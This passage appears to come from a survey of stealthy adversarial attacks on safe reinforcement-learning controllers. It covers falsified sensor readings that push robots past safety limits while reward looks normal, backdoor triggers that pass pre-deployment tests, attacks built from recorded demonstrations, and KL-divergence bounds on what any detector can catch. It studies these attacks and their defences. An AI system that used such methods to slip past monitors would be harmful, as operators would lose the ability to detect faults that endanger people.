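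Basing τ on how much the return normally varies makes more sense. In the drone task, the standard deviation of the normal return was 2.7, so a drop of 6.5 is unusual. In another of Liu and colleagues' tasks, where a simulated walking robot called Ant moves in circles, the standard deviation was 28.7, so a drop of 6.5 in one episode would be hard to tell from normal variation.

Any tolerance τ above zero also makes stealthy attacks possible in ordinary reinforcement learning, although the expected harm per episode cannot exceed τ. Small losses can still add up over many episodes. If a robot makes 200 deliveries a day and its operator overlooks a 2% drop, an attacker can prevent four deliveries a day, or more than a thousand a year.

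### Unexplained rises

Liu and colleagues limit how far an attack can lower the reward, but not how far it can raise it. They considered a two-sided definition, which would also count a large rise as a failure of stealth, but rejected it for two reasons. First, operators usually set a minimum for acceptable performance but no maximum, because it is hard to say what counts as too good. A late self-driving car may look faulty, while an early one may not. Second, two-sided attacks would probably be harder to find, since fewer candidates would qualify. This second reason matters to researchers in practice but doesn't affect what an operator would notice.

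Their first reason is plausible for operators who check only for failures. But in their Car-Run task, an attack designed to maximize reward raised the return from 560.9 to 625.1. That rise is almost 60 times the standard deviation of normal returns, which was 1.1. An upper limit of 570 would probably separate nearly all attacked episodes from normal ones.

A frozen policy doesn't improve with practice, so a lasting rise in reward must have an outside cause. The cause may be harmless, such as lighter traffic, but an operator has good reason to investigate. A rise is less informative when returns normally vary widely. In the Ant task, the same type of attack raised the return by 24%, from 186.7 to 232.4, but this increase is only 1.6 times the normal standard deviation.

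The choice of definition changes the verdict on real results. The first two rows below come from Liu and colleagues and the last two from Fan and colleagues, at their largest perturbation bounds:

| Task | Normal return | Return under attack | Change | No drop | Drop of at most 5% | Change of at most 5% either way |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone-Run, highest-cost attack | 346.1 | 339.6 | −1.9% | Fails | Passes | Passes |
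| Car-Run, highest-reward attack | 560.9 | 625.1 | +11.5% | Passes | Passes | Fails |
| MetaDrive | 256.5 | 246.7 | −3.8% | Fails | Passes | Passes |
| DroneRun | 1,137 | 963.9 | −15.2% | Fails | Fails | Fails |

In DroneRun, larger perturbation bounds reduced the loss of reward but did not eliminate it. Fan and colleagues report that as the bound increased, the return under attack rose from 829.0 to 963.9, and the cost rose too. The highest of these returns is still below the 1,137 they give for the unattacked policy in their comparison of defences.

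### Averages and single episodes

Like the cost limit, J_E and J_S apply to the average over many episodes, and single episodes can differ greatly from it.

Suppose a robot normally earns 100 in every episode. Under attack, it earns 102 in 98 out of 100 episodes and only 2 in the remaining two. The average is still 100, so J_S is zero and the attack is stealthy by the strict definition. But anyone who reviews individual episodes would notice the two very low rewards.

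An attack can also be detectable in the average return but not in single episodes. If the normal return varies with a standard deviation of 10, an attack that lowers every return by 2 is practically invisible in any one episode. But the average of 400 episodes has a standard error of only 0.5, so an operator who compares long-run averages could detect the attack. An operator who checks only averages or only single episodes would therefore miss one of the two attacks.

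A small drop in average return can hide much larger drops in individual runs. Liu and colleagues attacked drone controllers trained to keep their actions stable when readings change slightly. The average return fell by 7%, from 338.5 to 313.8, which a 10% tolerance would allow, but the standard deviation rose from 2.3 to 163.2. The results pool five separately trained controllers, so some may have failed badly while others did well.

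An evaluator can address this by also requiring, for example, that the reward in at least 99% of individual episodes stay within τ of the normal average. Normal episodes must meet the same condition, or it will cause false alarms.

### True and self-computed reward

So far, we have assumed that the operator knows the true reward. In the formal model, the reward R(s, a, s′) depends on the true states s and s′, but a deployed controller may not have access to them. If it calculates the reward from its readings, which the attacker has falsified, it gets R(ν(s), a, ν(s′)) instead.

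The lane-keeping car from earlier shows how much the true return can differ from the return the car calculates. Suppose the car earns one point per step for distance travelled and loses one point for each metre it is from the centre of the lane at the end of the step. Without an attack, it stays in the centre and earns 100 points in 100 steps. Under the constant one-metre shift, its true distances from the centre add up to about 99 metres, so its true return is about 1. The distances in its readings add up to only about 1 metre, so the car calculates a return of about 99.

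The true return has fallen by 99% and the recorded return by 1%. The attack would pass a reward check with a small tolerance, even if the attacker's only aim were to lower the true reward. In ordinary reinforcement learning, harm conflicts with stealth only if the operator sees the same reward that the attacker wants to reduce.

Franzmeyer and colleagues give a one-step example in which the recorded return would not change. The victim sees one of two starting states and chooses an action. The attacker sometimes shows it the wrong state, but each reading still appears as often as before. The victim's true expected return falls from 1 to 1/6. If the victim calculated its reward from its reading and action, the average would still be 1, because it would appear to choose correctly every time. More generally, an attack that leaves the probabilities of all readings and actions unchanged also leaves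 the average of any reward calculated from them unchanged.

Training software commonly calculates reward from reported states. Rathbun, Lin and colleagues (2026) note in *Beware Untrusted Simulators* that popular robotics simulators such as MuJoCo and PyBullet return only the state, leaving the user's software to calculate the reward. If the deployed controller uses the same software with live sensor readings, any falsified reading also affects its reward.

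An operator can avoid this by measuring at least part of the reward independently. In Fan and colleagues' test with a physical robot, the robot lost ten points each time it left the track, and a person recorded these exits. A delivery company could count confirmations from customers instead of relying on the robot's estimate of its position.

### Attacks that keep a task learnable

*Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* uses similar language, but its attacks have a different purpose, which is to help train robust agents. An agent learns little from attacks that are too weak, and has nothing to learn from if they are so strong that no policy can succeed. For example, an agent cannot learn to cross a narrow bridge if the attack removes all useful information whenever the agent reaches the bridge.

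The paper therefore limits the attack by what a policy adapted to it could still achieve. For a given state and action, let Q be the highest expected return without an attack and Q_worst the highest expected return under the worst permitted attack. An attack is *α-reward-preserving* if the best policy for coping with it can still achieve at least

Q_worst + α(Q − Q_worst)

If Q is 100, Q_worst is 20 and α is 0.6, a return of at least 68 must remain possible. This requirement does not constrain what the present policy earns. Suppose an attacker reverses the sign of the lane-keeping car's position reading, so that left appears as right. A retrained car could steer the opposite way and still earn all of the achievable reward. Without retraining, the present policy steers the car away from the centre. If the car starts 0.1 metres from the centre, its distance grows by half at every step and passes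 0.9 metres after six steps.

In practice, the limit is closer to a tolerated drop. Finding the best policy for every attack is too difficult with neural networks, so the method uses a *reference policy*, a copy of the agent that lags behind it in training. If the reference is a frozen victim, the victim must keep a share α of Q − Q_worst, so the tolerated drop is (1 − α)(Q − Q_worst). In the example above, that is 32 points out of 100, far more than most operators would overlook.

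The experiments used HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot. Lower values of α produced larger perturbations and lower returns, as intended. Agents trained with α between 0.3 and 0.7 performed well across a wide range of attack strengths, with the best results at 0.6. The paper mentions the risk that an agent under attack perceives conditions as normal, but the definition includes no condition on what the agent or its operator can detect.

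### Backdoors that wait for a trigger

A *backdoor* is a hidden fault that an attacker plants in a policy before deployment, often by interfering with its training. The policy works normally until its input contains a *trigger*, such as a coloured patch in a camera image, and then behaves as the attacker intended. In an observation attack, the harm comes from false readings given to a policy that has no planted fault.

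Backdoor researchers usually define stealth as normal performance while the trigger is absent. Rathbun and colleagues compare the backdoored policy with one trained by the same method without the attack. They take the absolute difference between the two policies' values in each state of the original task and average it over all states. Gains and losses therefore both count, and they cannot cancel out across states. The measure does not cover what happens after the trigger appears. In their demonstration, a small wheeled robot normally crosses an intersection safely, but the trigger makes it accelerate and crash.

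*Adversarial Inception Backdoor Attacks against Reinforcement Learning* (2024) also defines stealth by the agent's return when the trigger is absent, but notes that the most relevant definition can vary between applications. Wei and colleagues also require that the trigger change the probability of any next state only slightly. Their condition on the policy's value is meant to ensure that the policy passes testing before deployment.

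Guo and colleagues combine both ideas for safe reinforcement learning. Their definition requires the reward to be at least as high with the trigger as without it, which is Liu and colleagues' condition with the trigger in place of the false readings. It also requires the cost to stay within κ when the trigger is absent.

Suppose the best possible return is 100 and an honestly trained policy achieves it. A backdoored policy earns 99 without the trigger and 10 with it. The difference that Rathbun and colleagues measure is small, and the policy meets Wei and colleagues' value condition with a 5% tolerance, but it fails Guo and colleagues' test because the trigger lowers its reward. Testing before deployment would probably miss this backdoor. A reward monitor could detect it once the trigger appears, provided the attacker has not also falsified the reward. A buyer of the finished policy is in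 a weaker position than these definitions suggest, because they have no honestly trained copy to compare it with and may not know that 100 was possible.

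## How safety can fail while reward stays high

False readings can push a safe policy towards riskier behaviour that earns more reward. Liu and colleagues gave a short proof of this, tested it on simulated robots and trained controllers to resist attacks that exploit it.

### From higher reward to a broken limit

The proof uses three definitions. A policy is *feasible* if its expected cost is at most the limit κ. The *optimal* policy π* is the feasible policy with the highest expected return. A *tempting* policy is any policy with a higher expected return than π*, and a task with at least one such policy is a *tempting task*.

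The warehouse robot from the previous section has a cost limit of 5. Its best feasible policy might have a return of 200 and a cost of 1. A policy that cuts through an aisle where people work, with a return of 300 and a cost of 21, would then be tempting.

By Lemma 1, every tempting policy exceeds the cost limit. The most the robot can earn with a feasible policy, one whose cost is 5 or less, is 200. A tempting policy earns more than 200, so its cost must be above 5.

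Proposition 1 applies the lemma to an attack. The attacked controller π*∘ν is itself a policy, so if its return is above 200, it is tempting and its cost must exceed 5. In symbols:

if V_r(π*∘ν) > V_r(π*), then V_c(π*∘ν) > κ ≥ V_c(π*)

The attack raises both the return and the cost, so it passes the one-sided reward test and is still effective. In principle, the attacker doesn't need to know what counts as unsafe, because pushing the reward above its normal level is enough. However, the proposition sets no minimum on the size of the violation, so a return of 200.1 might come with a cost of only 5.01.

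### Where the argument can break down

A task is not tempting if its cost limit, κ, is loose enough to allow the highest-reward policy. An optimal victim then already earns the maximum reward, and no attack can raise its return. Liu and colleagues set these tasks aside because ordinary reinforcement learning can solve them. κ limits the total discounted cost, so their suggestion that a limit above the largest single-step cost would make every policy feasible is mistaken. With one point of cost per step and the discount factor of 0.995 from their experiments, the total could reach 200, so the limit would have to be at least 200 to guarantee that every policy is feasible.

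Proposition 1 also requires a perturbation bound large enough for false readings to raise the return. For some victims, no bound is large enough, because an attacker can only trigger actions that the victim would take in response to some reading. If a car's policy never requests more than the legal speed, false readings cannot make it speed. But if a car accelerates until its speedometer shows the limit, an attacker who lowers the reading by 10 km/h makes it drive 10 km/h over the limit.

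The least realistic assumption is that the victim is optimal. If the warehouse robot's trained policy earned only 180, an attack could raise its return to 195 without breaking the limit. Something similar happened in the Car-Run experiments, where one group of controllers normally earned 506. An attack designed to maximize cost raised their return to 553, but their average cost stayed at zero. Ordinarily trained controllers earned 561 at a cost of 0.16, so the first group could earn much more without becoming unsafe.

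Strictly, Lemma 1 also requires π* to be the best of all possible policies, not only of those that a particular neural network can represent, because the attacked controller may behave in a way that no network of that size could reproduce.

### Why the best safe policy has no margin

Liu and colleagues also proved that the optimal policy of a tempting task has a cost exactly equal to the limit κ (Lemma 2). Any attack that adds to this cost therefore breaks the limit.

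The warehouse robot illustrates the proof. Its careful policy costs 1, which leaves 4 points of the limit unused. Suppose the robot draws lots before each episode, taking the shortcut with probability 0.2 and following the careful policy otherwise. Its expected cost is 0.2 × 21 + 0.8 × 1 = 5, which is within the limit, and its expected return is 0.2 × 300 + 0.8 × 200 = 220. The careful policy was therefore not optimal after all. The same trick improves any feasible policy π that costs less than κ, by mixing in a tempting policy π′ with probability

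α = (κ − V_c(π)) / (V_c(π′) − V_c(π))

To carry out this mixture, the robot must remember the result of the draw for the whole episode. An ordinary policy depends only on the current reading, so Liu and colleagues enlarge the class of policies by adding an indicator, 0 or 1, that the robot sets at the start and then keeps. They note that most tasks don't need the enlargement, because some ordinary policy will have a cost of exactly κ. The existence of such a policy isn't enough to make the enlargement unnecessary, since it might earn less reward than a policy whose cost is below the limit.

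A standard result on constrained Markov decision processes shows that a policy without memory can match the mixture's expected return and cost. In each state, the robot chooses every action as often as the mixture would on average, with later visits discounted. Allowing mixtures therefore matters only for narrower classes of policies, such as those that never choose at random.

The mixture also makes it harder to infer harm from reward. When the best safe return is at least 220, a return of 203 is no longer proof that the robot has broken its limit.

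The trained victims in the experiments had a cost limit of 5. Without an attack, four of the six groups had an average cost below 1.4, so an attack had to raise their average cost by more than 3.6 to break the limit.

### Maximum reward and maximum cost

The two results suggest two attacks. The *maximum-reward attack* chooses the false readings that give the victim the highest possible return:

ν_MR = arg max over ν of V_r(π∘ν)

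The *maximum-cost attack* chooses those that cause the most expected cost:

ν_MC = arg max over ν of V_c(π∘ν)

In both cases, ν must stay within the perturbation bound ε. Liu and colleagues proved that both maxima exist and that the attacker gains nothing by choosing readings at random. Their proof treats the attacker as an agent with its own decision process, where each action is a false reading and the score is the victim's reward or cost.

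Finding the exact maximum is impractical when the victim is a neural network, so the experiments used approximations based on *critics*, networks that estimate how much reward or cost will follow an action. The results below are for these approximations.

### Results in six simulated tasks

The experiments used three simulated robots (a car, a drone and the walking robot Ant) in two types of task. In the Run tasks, the robot earns reward for covering distance between two boundaries, and crossing a boundary or exceeding a speed limit counts as a safety violation. The robot can therefore earn more reward by going too fast. In the Circle tasks, the robot earns reward for moving clockwise around a circle, but the safe region is narrower than the circle, so following the whole circle takes the robot outside the safe region.

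The victims learned with PPO-Lagrangian, a training method that increases the penalty for cost while the policy exceeds its limit and relaxes the penalty afterwards. The ℓ∞ bound was 0.05 for the car and 0.025 for the other robots. Each result averages 50 episodes for each of five separately trained controllers:

| Task | Normal reward | Normal cost | Maximum reward: reward | Maximum reward: cost | Maximum cost: reward | Maximum cost: cost |
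|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car-Run | 560.9 | 0.2 | 625.1 | 184.1 | 624.9 | 184.0 |
| Drone-Run | 346.1 | 0.0 | 359.0 | 78.8 | 339.6 | 79.0 |
| Ant-Run | 703.1 | 1.3 | 714.4 | 120.7 | 692.9 | 65.6 |
| Car-Circle | 446.8 | 1.3 | 296.2 | 89.2 | 248.1 | 38.6 |
| Drone-Circle | 706.9 | 4.6 | 121.9 | 20.0 | 153.2 | 24.1 |
| Ant-Circle | 186.7 | 4.5 | 232.4 | 80.6 | 185.9 | 67.4 |

Both attacks pushed cost above the limit in all six tasks. In Car-Run, they had almost identical effects, probably because speeding raises both reward and cost. Episodes lasted 200 steps, so a cost of 184 means the car violated its constraints for much of the run.

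The maximum-reward attack met the strict definition of stealth, which allows no fall in average return, in four of the six tasks. The maximum-cost attack met it only in Car-Run. The maximum-cost attack lowered the return by 1.9% in Drone-Run, 1.5% in Ant-Run and 0.4% in Ant-Circle, so it would count as stealthy in four tasks if the definition allowed a 5% fall.

Attacks designed to reduce reward did much less harm to safety. One such attack cut the return in Car-Run from 561 to 497, and the cost fell to zero. In Ant-Run, it cut the return from 703 to 498, with a cost of 0.03. A robot that runs more slowly is further from its speed limit. An evaluator who tests a safe controller only with attacks on its reward could therefore conclude that it is robust, even if a different attack would make it break its limit at almost every step.

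A common attack in ordinary reinforcement learning pushes the victim's actions as far as possible from normal. Its effect varied by task. In Car-Run, the cost was 0.04, lower than without an attack, but in Drone-Circle it was 42, higher than under either of the attacks designed for safe reinforcement learning.

Liu and colleagues found the same weakness in Car-Run controllers trained with three methods other than PPO-Lagrangian. The maximum-reward attack raised the return from 509 to 540 for FOCOPS and from 530 to 534 for CVPO, with costs of 25 and 14. For SAC-Lagrangian, the cost ranged from 15 to 159 depending on a training setting that controls how randomly the policy acts, and more randomness did not protect the controller.

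### Why reward fell in two Circle tasks

The maximum-reward attack lowered the return by 34% in Car-Circle and by 83% in Drone-Circle. An attacker can always leave a reading unchanged, so the true maximum can never be below the normal return. The attack's approximation of that maximum must therefore have failed.

Errors in the critics are a likely cause. By the *policy improvement theorem*, the return cannot fall if, in every state, the new action is at least as good as the old one, judged by the old policy's true values. An attack with accurate critics and a successful search would meet this condition. The theorem applies to discounted return, but discounting can hardly explain a fall of 83%. Liu and colleagues believe that the strength of their attacks depends heavily on the quality of the critics.

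The costs have the same problem. By definition, no attack within the bound can cause more cost than the true maximum-cost attack. Yet the maximum-reward attack caused more than twice as much cost as the tested maximum-cost attack in Car-Circle, and clearly more in Ant-Run and Ant-Circle. Liu and colleagues call the maximum-reward attack's strength surprising. The simplest explanation is that the tested maximum-cost attack fell well short of the true maximum, which would mean the table understates the worst case.

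Errors in the attack may also lose more reward in the Circle tasks. In a Run task, almost any false reading that makes the robot go faster raises its reward. In a Circle task, the reward shrinks with distance from the circle, so an attack has to steer the robot along a particular path, and an error in either direction loses reward. Crashes may have contributed in Drone-Circle. Fan and colleagues, who used a different attack in the same task, found that the share of episodes ending early rose from 4% to 94% as the bound grew from 0.01 to 0.20. A crashed drone stops accumulating reward and cost, which would explain why both are low.

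The Circle tasks are still vulnerable to stealthy attacks. The maximum-reward attack raised the return of FOCOPS controllers in Car-Circle from 304 to 383, with a safety cost of 49. It also raised the return of controllers trained to keep their actions stable from 436 to 469, with a safety cost of 94. An operator can't rely on a fall in reward to reveal an attack, because the fall depends on the quality of the attacker's critics.

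### Training on falsified readings

Robust training is the main defense against these attacks. Liu and colleagues adapted adversarial training to safe reinforcement learning, so that the controller learns to maximize its return while keeping its cost under attack within the limit κ.

In theory, if a controller trained against the maximum-cost attack keeps its cost within κ under that attack, its cost stays within κ under every other attack with the same bound. Training against the maximum-reward attack guarantees less. If the cost stays within κ under that attack, no attack within the bound can raise the controller's return above the best safe value, but an attack that lowers the return could still push the cost above κ.

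The next table shows the normal reward of each controller and its cost under the maximum-cost and maximum-reward attacks, in that order:

| Task | Usual training: reward | Trained against maximum cost: reward | Cost under attack | Trained against maximum reward: reward | Cost under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car-Run | 561 | 506 | 0.0 / 0.0 | 498 | 0.0 / 0.0 |
| Drone-Run | 346 | 263 | 3.0 / 13.5 | 226 | 3.6 / 6.6 |
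| Ant-Run | 703 | 615 | 2.2 / 5.3 | 596 | 1.0 / 1.6 |
| Car-Circle | 447 | 270 | 1.4 / 9.0 | 275 | 2.2 / 1.7 |
| Drone-Circle | 707 | 310 | 0.9 / 11.2 | 358 | 6.8 / 2.4 |
| Ant-Circle | 187 | 122 | 1.9 / 9.0 | 123 | 5.7 / 3.0 |

In Car-Run, the cost under attack fell from 184 to practically zero, while the normal reward fell by 10%. Training against the maximum-cost attack reduced normal reward by 40% in Car-Circle and by 56% in Drone-Circle. Some loss of reward is unavoidable in every episode, attacked or not, because a car whose speedometer may be wrong has to drive more slowly to be sure of staying under the limit.

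The guarantee did not hold in practice. All six groups trained against the maximum-cost attack averaged less than 5 points of cost under it. If that attack had been the true worst case, no other attack within the bound could have pushed the cost above 5, but the maximum-reward attack did in five of the six tasks. A controller that passes a test with one approximate attack may still fail against another, so an evaluator should try several.

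Training a controller to keep its actions stable helps in ordinary reinforcement learning, but it preserved reward better than safety. In Ant-Run, controllers trained this way earned a reward of 700 when not attacked, almost as much as undefended controllers. Under the maximum-reward attack, however, their safety cost was 123, slightly higher than with no defence.

A smaller trade-off may be possible. *Robust Adversarial Training for Sequential Decision Making in Safety-Critical Cyber-Physical Systems*, an undated preprint by Amiri, reports over 80% fewer safety violations under strong attacks on lane-keeping and power-grid controllers, with only a minor loss of normal performance. But an 80% reduction can still leave a controller unsafe. A cost of 184 under attack would fall to about 37, far above a limit of 5.

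### Attackers who know the safety rule

The attacks described so far used the victim's critics, which few outsiders could obtain. A written safety rule is easier to get. *Vulnerability Analysis for Safe Reinforcement Learning in Cyber-Physical Systems* (Jiang, Liu and Kong, 2026) studies attackers who know the rule the controller is supposed to follow.

They write such rules in *signal temporal logic*, a formal language for requirements over time, such as "always stay below 10 metres per second and eventually reach the destination". The logic assigns each run a number that is positive if the run meets the requirement and negative if it doesn't. For an "always" requirement, this number is the smallest margin at any step. If the car drives at 8, 9 and 9.5 metres per second, its score for the speed limit is 0.5. A single step at 10.2 makes that score −0.2, however well the car drives afterwards.

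This standard is stricter than an expected-cost limit. The warehouse robot that takes its shortcut in one run out of five meets a cost limit of 5, but it breaks an "always" rule every time it takes the shortcut. Because an "always" rule permits no violations, the mixing argument behind Lemma 2 doesn't apply.

Jiang and colleagues argue that an attack that lowers reward may only make a vehicle late, whereas one that uses the safety rule can lead it into an obstacle. They report that their safety-rule attacks cause more violations than reward-lowering attacks and remain stealthy.

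An attacker may be able to infer a secret rule from data, using a technique called *specification mining*. *Vulnerability Exploration of Safe Reinforcement Learning in Cyber-Physical Systems via STL Mining* (Fan, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) studies attacks that use this technique and concentrate on the time intervals when interference matters most.

### Attackers who have only recordings

The demonstration study by Fan and colleagues assumes an even weaker attacker. The attacker has 20 recorded episodes of safe behaviour, but no access to the victim's internals, no knowledge of the true safety rule and no feedback on whether a violation has occurred. The recordings still help because they show which situations a careful controller avoids.

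The researchers attacked one controller in each of five tasks, with three perturbation bounds per task and 50 episodes per bound. Average safety cost rose as follows:

| Task | Bounds | Cost without attack | Cost at smallest bound | Cost at largest bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CarCircle | 0.05–0.20 | 1.14 | 80.60 | 124.80 |
| CarRun | 0.05–0.20 | 0.10 | 1.88 | 256.62 |
| DroneCircle | 0.01–0.05 | 0.16 | 27.18 | 54.82 |
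| DroneRun | 0.05–0.20 | 0.00 | 8.68 | 256.14 |
| MetaDrive | 0.003–0.007 | 0.01 | 7.73 | 11.93 |

At the largest bound in the two Run tasks, the robots violated a constraint in about 256 of 300 steps. At the smallest bound, the cost in CarRun was only 1.88. Liu and colleagues' attacks, which used the victim's critics, caused a cost of 184 at the same nominal bound in their version of the task. An attacker with limited access may therefore need to make larger changes.

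The headline result is that the attack beat every rival with the same access in 12 of 15 conditions, but those rivals were forms of random noise. In the other three conditions (CarRun at the smallest bound and DroneRun at the two smaller ones), random noise did more damage than the attack. The stronger finding is that the attack beat both the maximum-cost and maximum-reward attacks in 7 conditions, including all three in MetaDrive. This is further evidence that those two attacks can fall well short of the worst case.

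Reward stayed close to normal in MetaDrive but not in DroneRun. In MetaDrive, cost counted only the steps in which the car exceeded 10 km/h. Collisions and leaving the road ended the episode but added no cost, so the figure of 11.93 does not include them.

The recordings need not come from the victim. In 11 pairings of separately trained controllers, Fan and colleagues used recordings of one controller to attack the other. The median cost was 1.03 times the cost with the victim's own recordings. In CarRun, attacks on two controllers failed with the victim's own recordings but succeeded with the other controller's, raising the cost from 4.9 to 102.4 for one victim and from 0 to 129.8 for the other. Keeping a controller's recordings private may therefore give little protection if recordings of another safe controller for the same task are public. The researchers did not test recordings from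 different tasks or from robots that move differently.

Fan and colleagues contrast their attack with the one in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Behavior Manipulation* (Yamabe, Fukuchi and Sakuma, ICLR 2026). They say that Yamabe and colleagues' attack starts from recordings of the behaviour the attacker wants, and that the victim has to take part while the attacker trains. That attacker has to find or produce examples of unsafe behaviour, whereas the attacker in the demonstration study needs only examples of safe behaviour, which developers share for ordinary research.

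### A test on a physical robot

Fan and colleagues also attacked a small wheeled robot on an indoor track. Its controller read forward speed, turning rate and a compressed version of the camera image. A run lasted up to 300 steps. The researchers measured cost as the share of those steps in which the robot moved or turned too fast. If the robot left the track, they also counted all the remaining steps.

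The robot left the track in 17 of 19 runs under attack, half of them within 93 steps. It stayed on the track in all 20 runs without an attack and all five with random noise of the same size. Average cost was 65% under attack and 9% without. Two other attacks with the same access drove it off the track in 10 of 25 runs. An attack that used the victim's own cost critic did so in only 3 of 10, because the critic gave almost the same estimate for every reading within the bound.

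The attack was effective but not stealthy, because anyone watching the reward or the robot would have noticed it. The robot could earn at most one point per step and lost ten for leaving the track, so a run that ended at step 93 earned at most 83 points, while a full run could earn up to 300.

The attacker also had access to the robot's perception software and altered the compressed image rather than deceiving the camera itself. An attacker who can only place objects in front of the camera would face a harder problem.

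### Defences against recorded demonstrations

Fan and colleagues tested their attack on defended controllers that Liu and colleagues had released. The table shows average cost at a bound of 0.10. The last three rows are versions of the training that keeps actions stable:

| Training | CarCircle | DroneCircle | DroneRun |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 96.8 | 43.2 | 65.6 |
| Adversarial, maximum reward | 66.6 | 29.1 | 210.3 |
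| Adversarial, maximum cost | 65.1 | 43.2 | 108.2 |
| Random noise | 71.9 | 46.7 | 259.2 |
| Stable actions | 56.1 | 15.3 | 28.6 |
| Stable actions, maximum cost | 0.8 | 9.9 | 0.0 |
| Stable actions, maximum reward | 31.3 | 13.8 | – |

(Fan and colleagues excluded the missing case because the controller earned almost nothing even without an attack.)

The ranking is nearly the reverse of the one in Liu and colleagues' experiments, where adversarial training gave the best protection. The larger perturbation bound may be part of the reason. Liu and colleagues trained the car controllers with a bound of 0.05 and the drone controllers with a bound of 0.025. If the released controllers used the same settings, an attack at 0.10 was twice the training bound for the cars and four times the training bound for the drones.

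The increases in DroneRun are less alarming than they look because they start from a low baseline. The cost with no defence was only 65.6 because the attack did less damage than random noise at this bound. Each figure also comes from a single trained controller.

Stable-action training reduced the cost in every task, but in DroneRun it also lowered the normal return from 1,137 to 553. Its protection also depends on the attacker. The maximum-cost version held the cost in CarCircle to 0.8 against an attacker with recordings. However, Liu and colleagues reported a cost of 91 for controllers trained this way when the attack used the controllers' own critics and only half the perturbation bound.

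Another possible defence is to spoil the recordings before releasing them. Fan and colleagues did this by adding noise or replacing some recordings with random behaviour. In DroneCircle, this weakened the attack in 14 of 15 conditions but made the recordings far less useful to honest researchers. Controllers that learned to imitate them earned a reward of at most 387, compared with 740 from clean recordings. In CarCircle, the attack had 71% to 125% of its original effect. In DroneRun, at the two smaller bounds, spoiling the recordings made the attack 2.4 to 25 times more harmful.

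Driving more cautiously also helped. Some CarRun controllers trained with FOCOPS were slower than the main victim, with normal returns of 721 to 794 instead of 853. They incurred no cost at bounds up to 0.10, even when the attacker had direct access to the policy. This agrees with Lemma 2, in which a controller at its limit has no safety margin. But the margin must be large enough for the attack. At a bound of 0.20, the cost for these controllers rose to between 29 and 68, and Liu and colleagues' critic-based attacks caused a cost of about 25 in their own FOCOPS controllers at a bound of 0.05.

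## Matching the statistics of normal operation

An operator without a second sensor or a trustworthy score can still compare the controller's record of readings and actions with normal operation. To fool this operator, an attacker has to make that record look statistically normal. Control engineers studied this problem before reinforcement-learning researchers did, because power grids and industrial plants also act on signals that an attacker could replace. These engineers call such an attack *false-data injection*.

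Most early studies were about whether an attack could get past one particular detector. Bai, Pasqualetti and Gupta (2017), in *Data-Injection Attacks in Stochastic Control Systems*, cite a 2010 paper by Mo and Sinopoli as an example. An attack that passes one test may fail another, so Bai and colleagues looked for a measure that limits how well any detector can perform. They chose the *KL divergence*, which measures how different two probability distributions are.

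### Why KL divergence limits every detector

A detector has to decide whether the system is running normally or under attack. Its false-alarm rate α is the share of normal episodes in which it raises an alarm, and its detection rate D is the share of attacked episodes in which it does so. A detector that ignores the record and raises an alarm at random in 3% of episodes has α = D = 3%. An attack is perfectly stealthy if no detector can do better than random guessing.

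Let P(x) be the probability of a record x in normal operation and Q(x) its probability under attack. By the Neyman–Pearson theorem, a standard result in statistics, the best detector raises an alarm when the ratio Q(x)/P(x) is above some threshold. The KL divergence averages the logarithm of the inverse ratio over normal records:

KL(P‖Q) = Σₓ P(x) ln(P(x)/Q(x))

With natural logarithms, the unit is the *nat*. The divergence is zero only if P and Q are identical.

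A detector reduces the whole record to a yes or a no. Discarding information cannot make two distributions easier to tell apart, so the divergence between the detector's answers cannot exceed the divergence between the records. If the attacker keeps KL(P‖Q) at or below a limit η, every detector must satisfy

α ln(α/D) + (1 − α) ln((1 − α)/(1 − D)) ≤ η

For η = 0.02 and a false-alarm rate of 3%, the detection rate D can be at most about 7.7%. Even a detector with unlimited computing power and full knowledge of the attacker's method would miss more than nine in ten attacked episodes.

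This limit applies to a single episode. Divergences add up across independent episodes, so if the operator pools 100 of them, the total is 2 nats and the same inequality allows a detection rate of up to 89%. A real detector may do much worse, but the attacker no longer has a useful guarantee. Only an attack with zero divergence stays undetectable no matter how many episodes the operator collects.

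Divergence also accumulates within a long episode. *Attacks on Perception-Based Control Systems* (2022) criticises definitions that limit the divergence per time step, because the total can then grow in proportion to time until a detector has enough evidence. The paper limits the total instead. It also uses the bound D − α ≤ √(1 − e^(−KL)), which is 0.93 for a divergence of 2 nats. *Pinsker's inequality* gives another upper bound, √(KL/2). This is tighter for small divergences (0.10 instead of 0.14 at 0.02 nats), but from 2 nats upwards it is useless, because it is at least 1 and D − α never exceeds 1.

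Let P be the distribution of what the operator sees per episode in normal operation, and Q the distribution under attack. KL(P‖Q) and KL(Q‖P) usually differ. Franzmeyer and colleagues limit KL(P‖Q), while Bai and colleagues limit KL(Q‖P). Suppose an attacker leaves 98% of episodes alone and inserts a reading that is impossible in normal operation into the rest. KL(P‖Q) is then only −ln 0.98, or about 0.02, because most episodes look normal. But KL(Q‖P) is infinite, because the inserted reading has zero probability under P and would prove that something was wrong. An attacker who must never leave such proof needs a limit on KL(Q‖P).

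### False commands with honest sensors

Bai and colleagues studied linear systems, in which the next state is a weighted sum of the present state and the control input, plus random noise. The attacker replaces the control inputs but does not tamper with the sensors. The controller estimates the state with a *Kalman filter*, which predicts each sensor reading and corrects its estimate using the gap between the predicted and actual readings.

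An attack is *strictly stealthy* if no detector ever has a detection rate above its false-alarm rate, which is true exactly when the divergence from normal operation is zero at all times. A weaker definition considers detectors that keep catching at least a fixed share of attacks as the record grows, and limits how quickly their false-alarm rate can fall towards zero. If the divergence is 0.01 nats per step, the false-alarm rate can fall no faster than roughly e^(−0.01k) after k steps. That is about 0.37 after 100 steps but only 0.00005 after 1,000, so an attack that meets this definition can still become easy to detect in a long enough record.

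The divergence in this model can come from an unusual distribution of individual prediction gaps or from dependence between successive gaps, which should be independent. A detector that checks each reading separately misses the dependence, even if it is the main sign of the attack.

Bai and colleagues also proved how much harm an attacker can do at a given divergence. In a system with one sensor, an attacker limited to 0.01 nats per step can raise the squared error of the controller's predictions by at most 21% of the normal variance of the prediction gap. With a limit a hundred times smaller, the maximum is still 2%. For small divergences, the harm thus shrinks only with the square root of the divergence. They showed that an attacker can reach this maximum in a broad class of systems. *Fundamental Stealthiness-Distortion Tradeoffs in Dynamical Systems under Injection Attacks* (2020) derives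 similar trade-offs for linear systems from the frequencies present in their signals.

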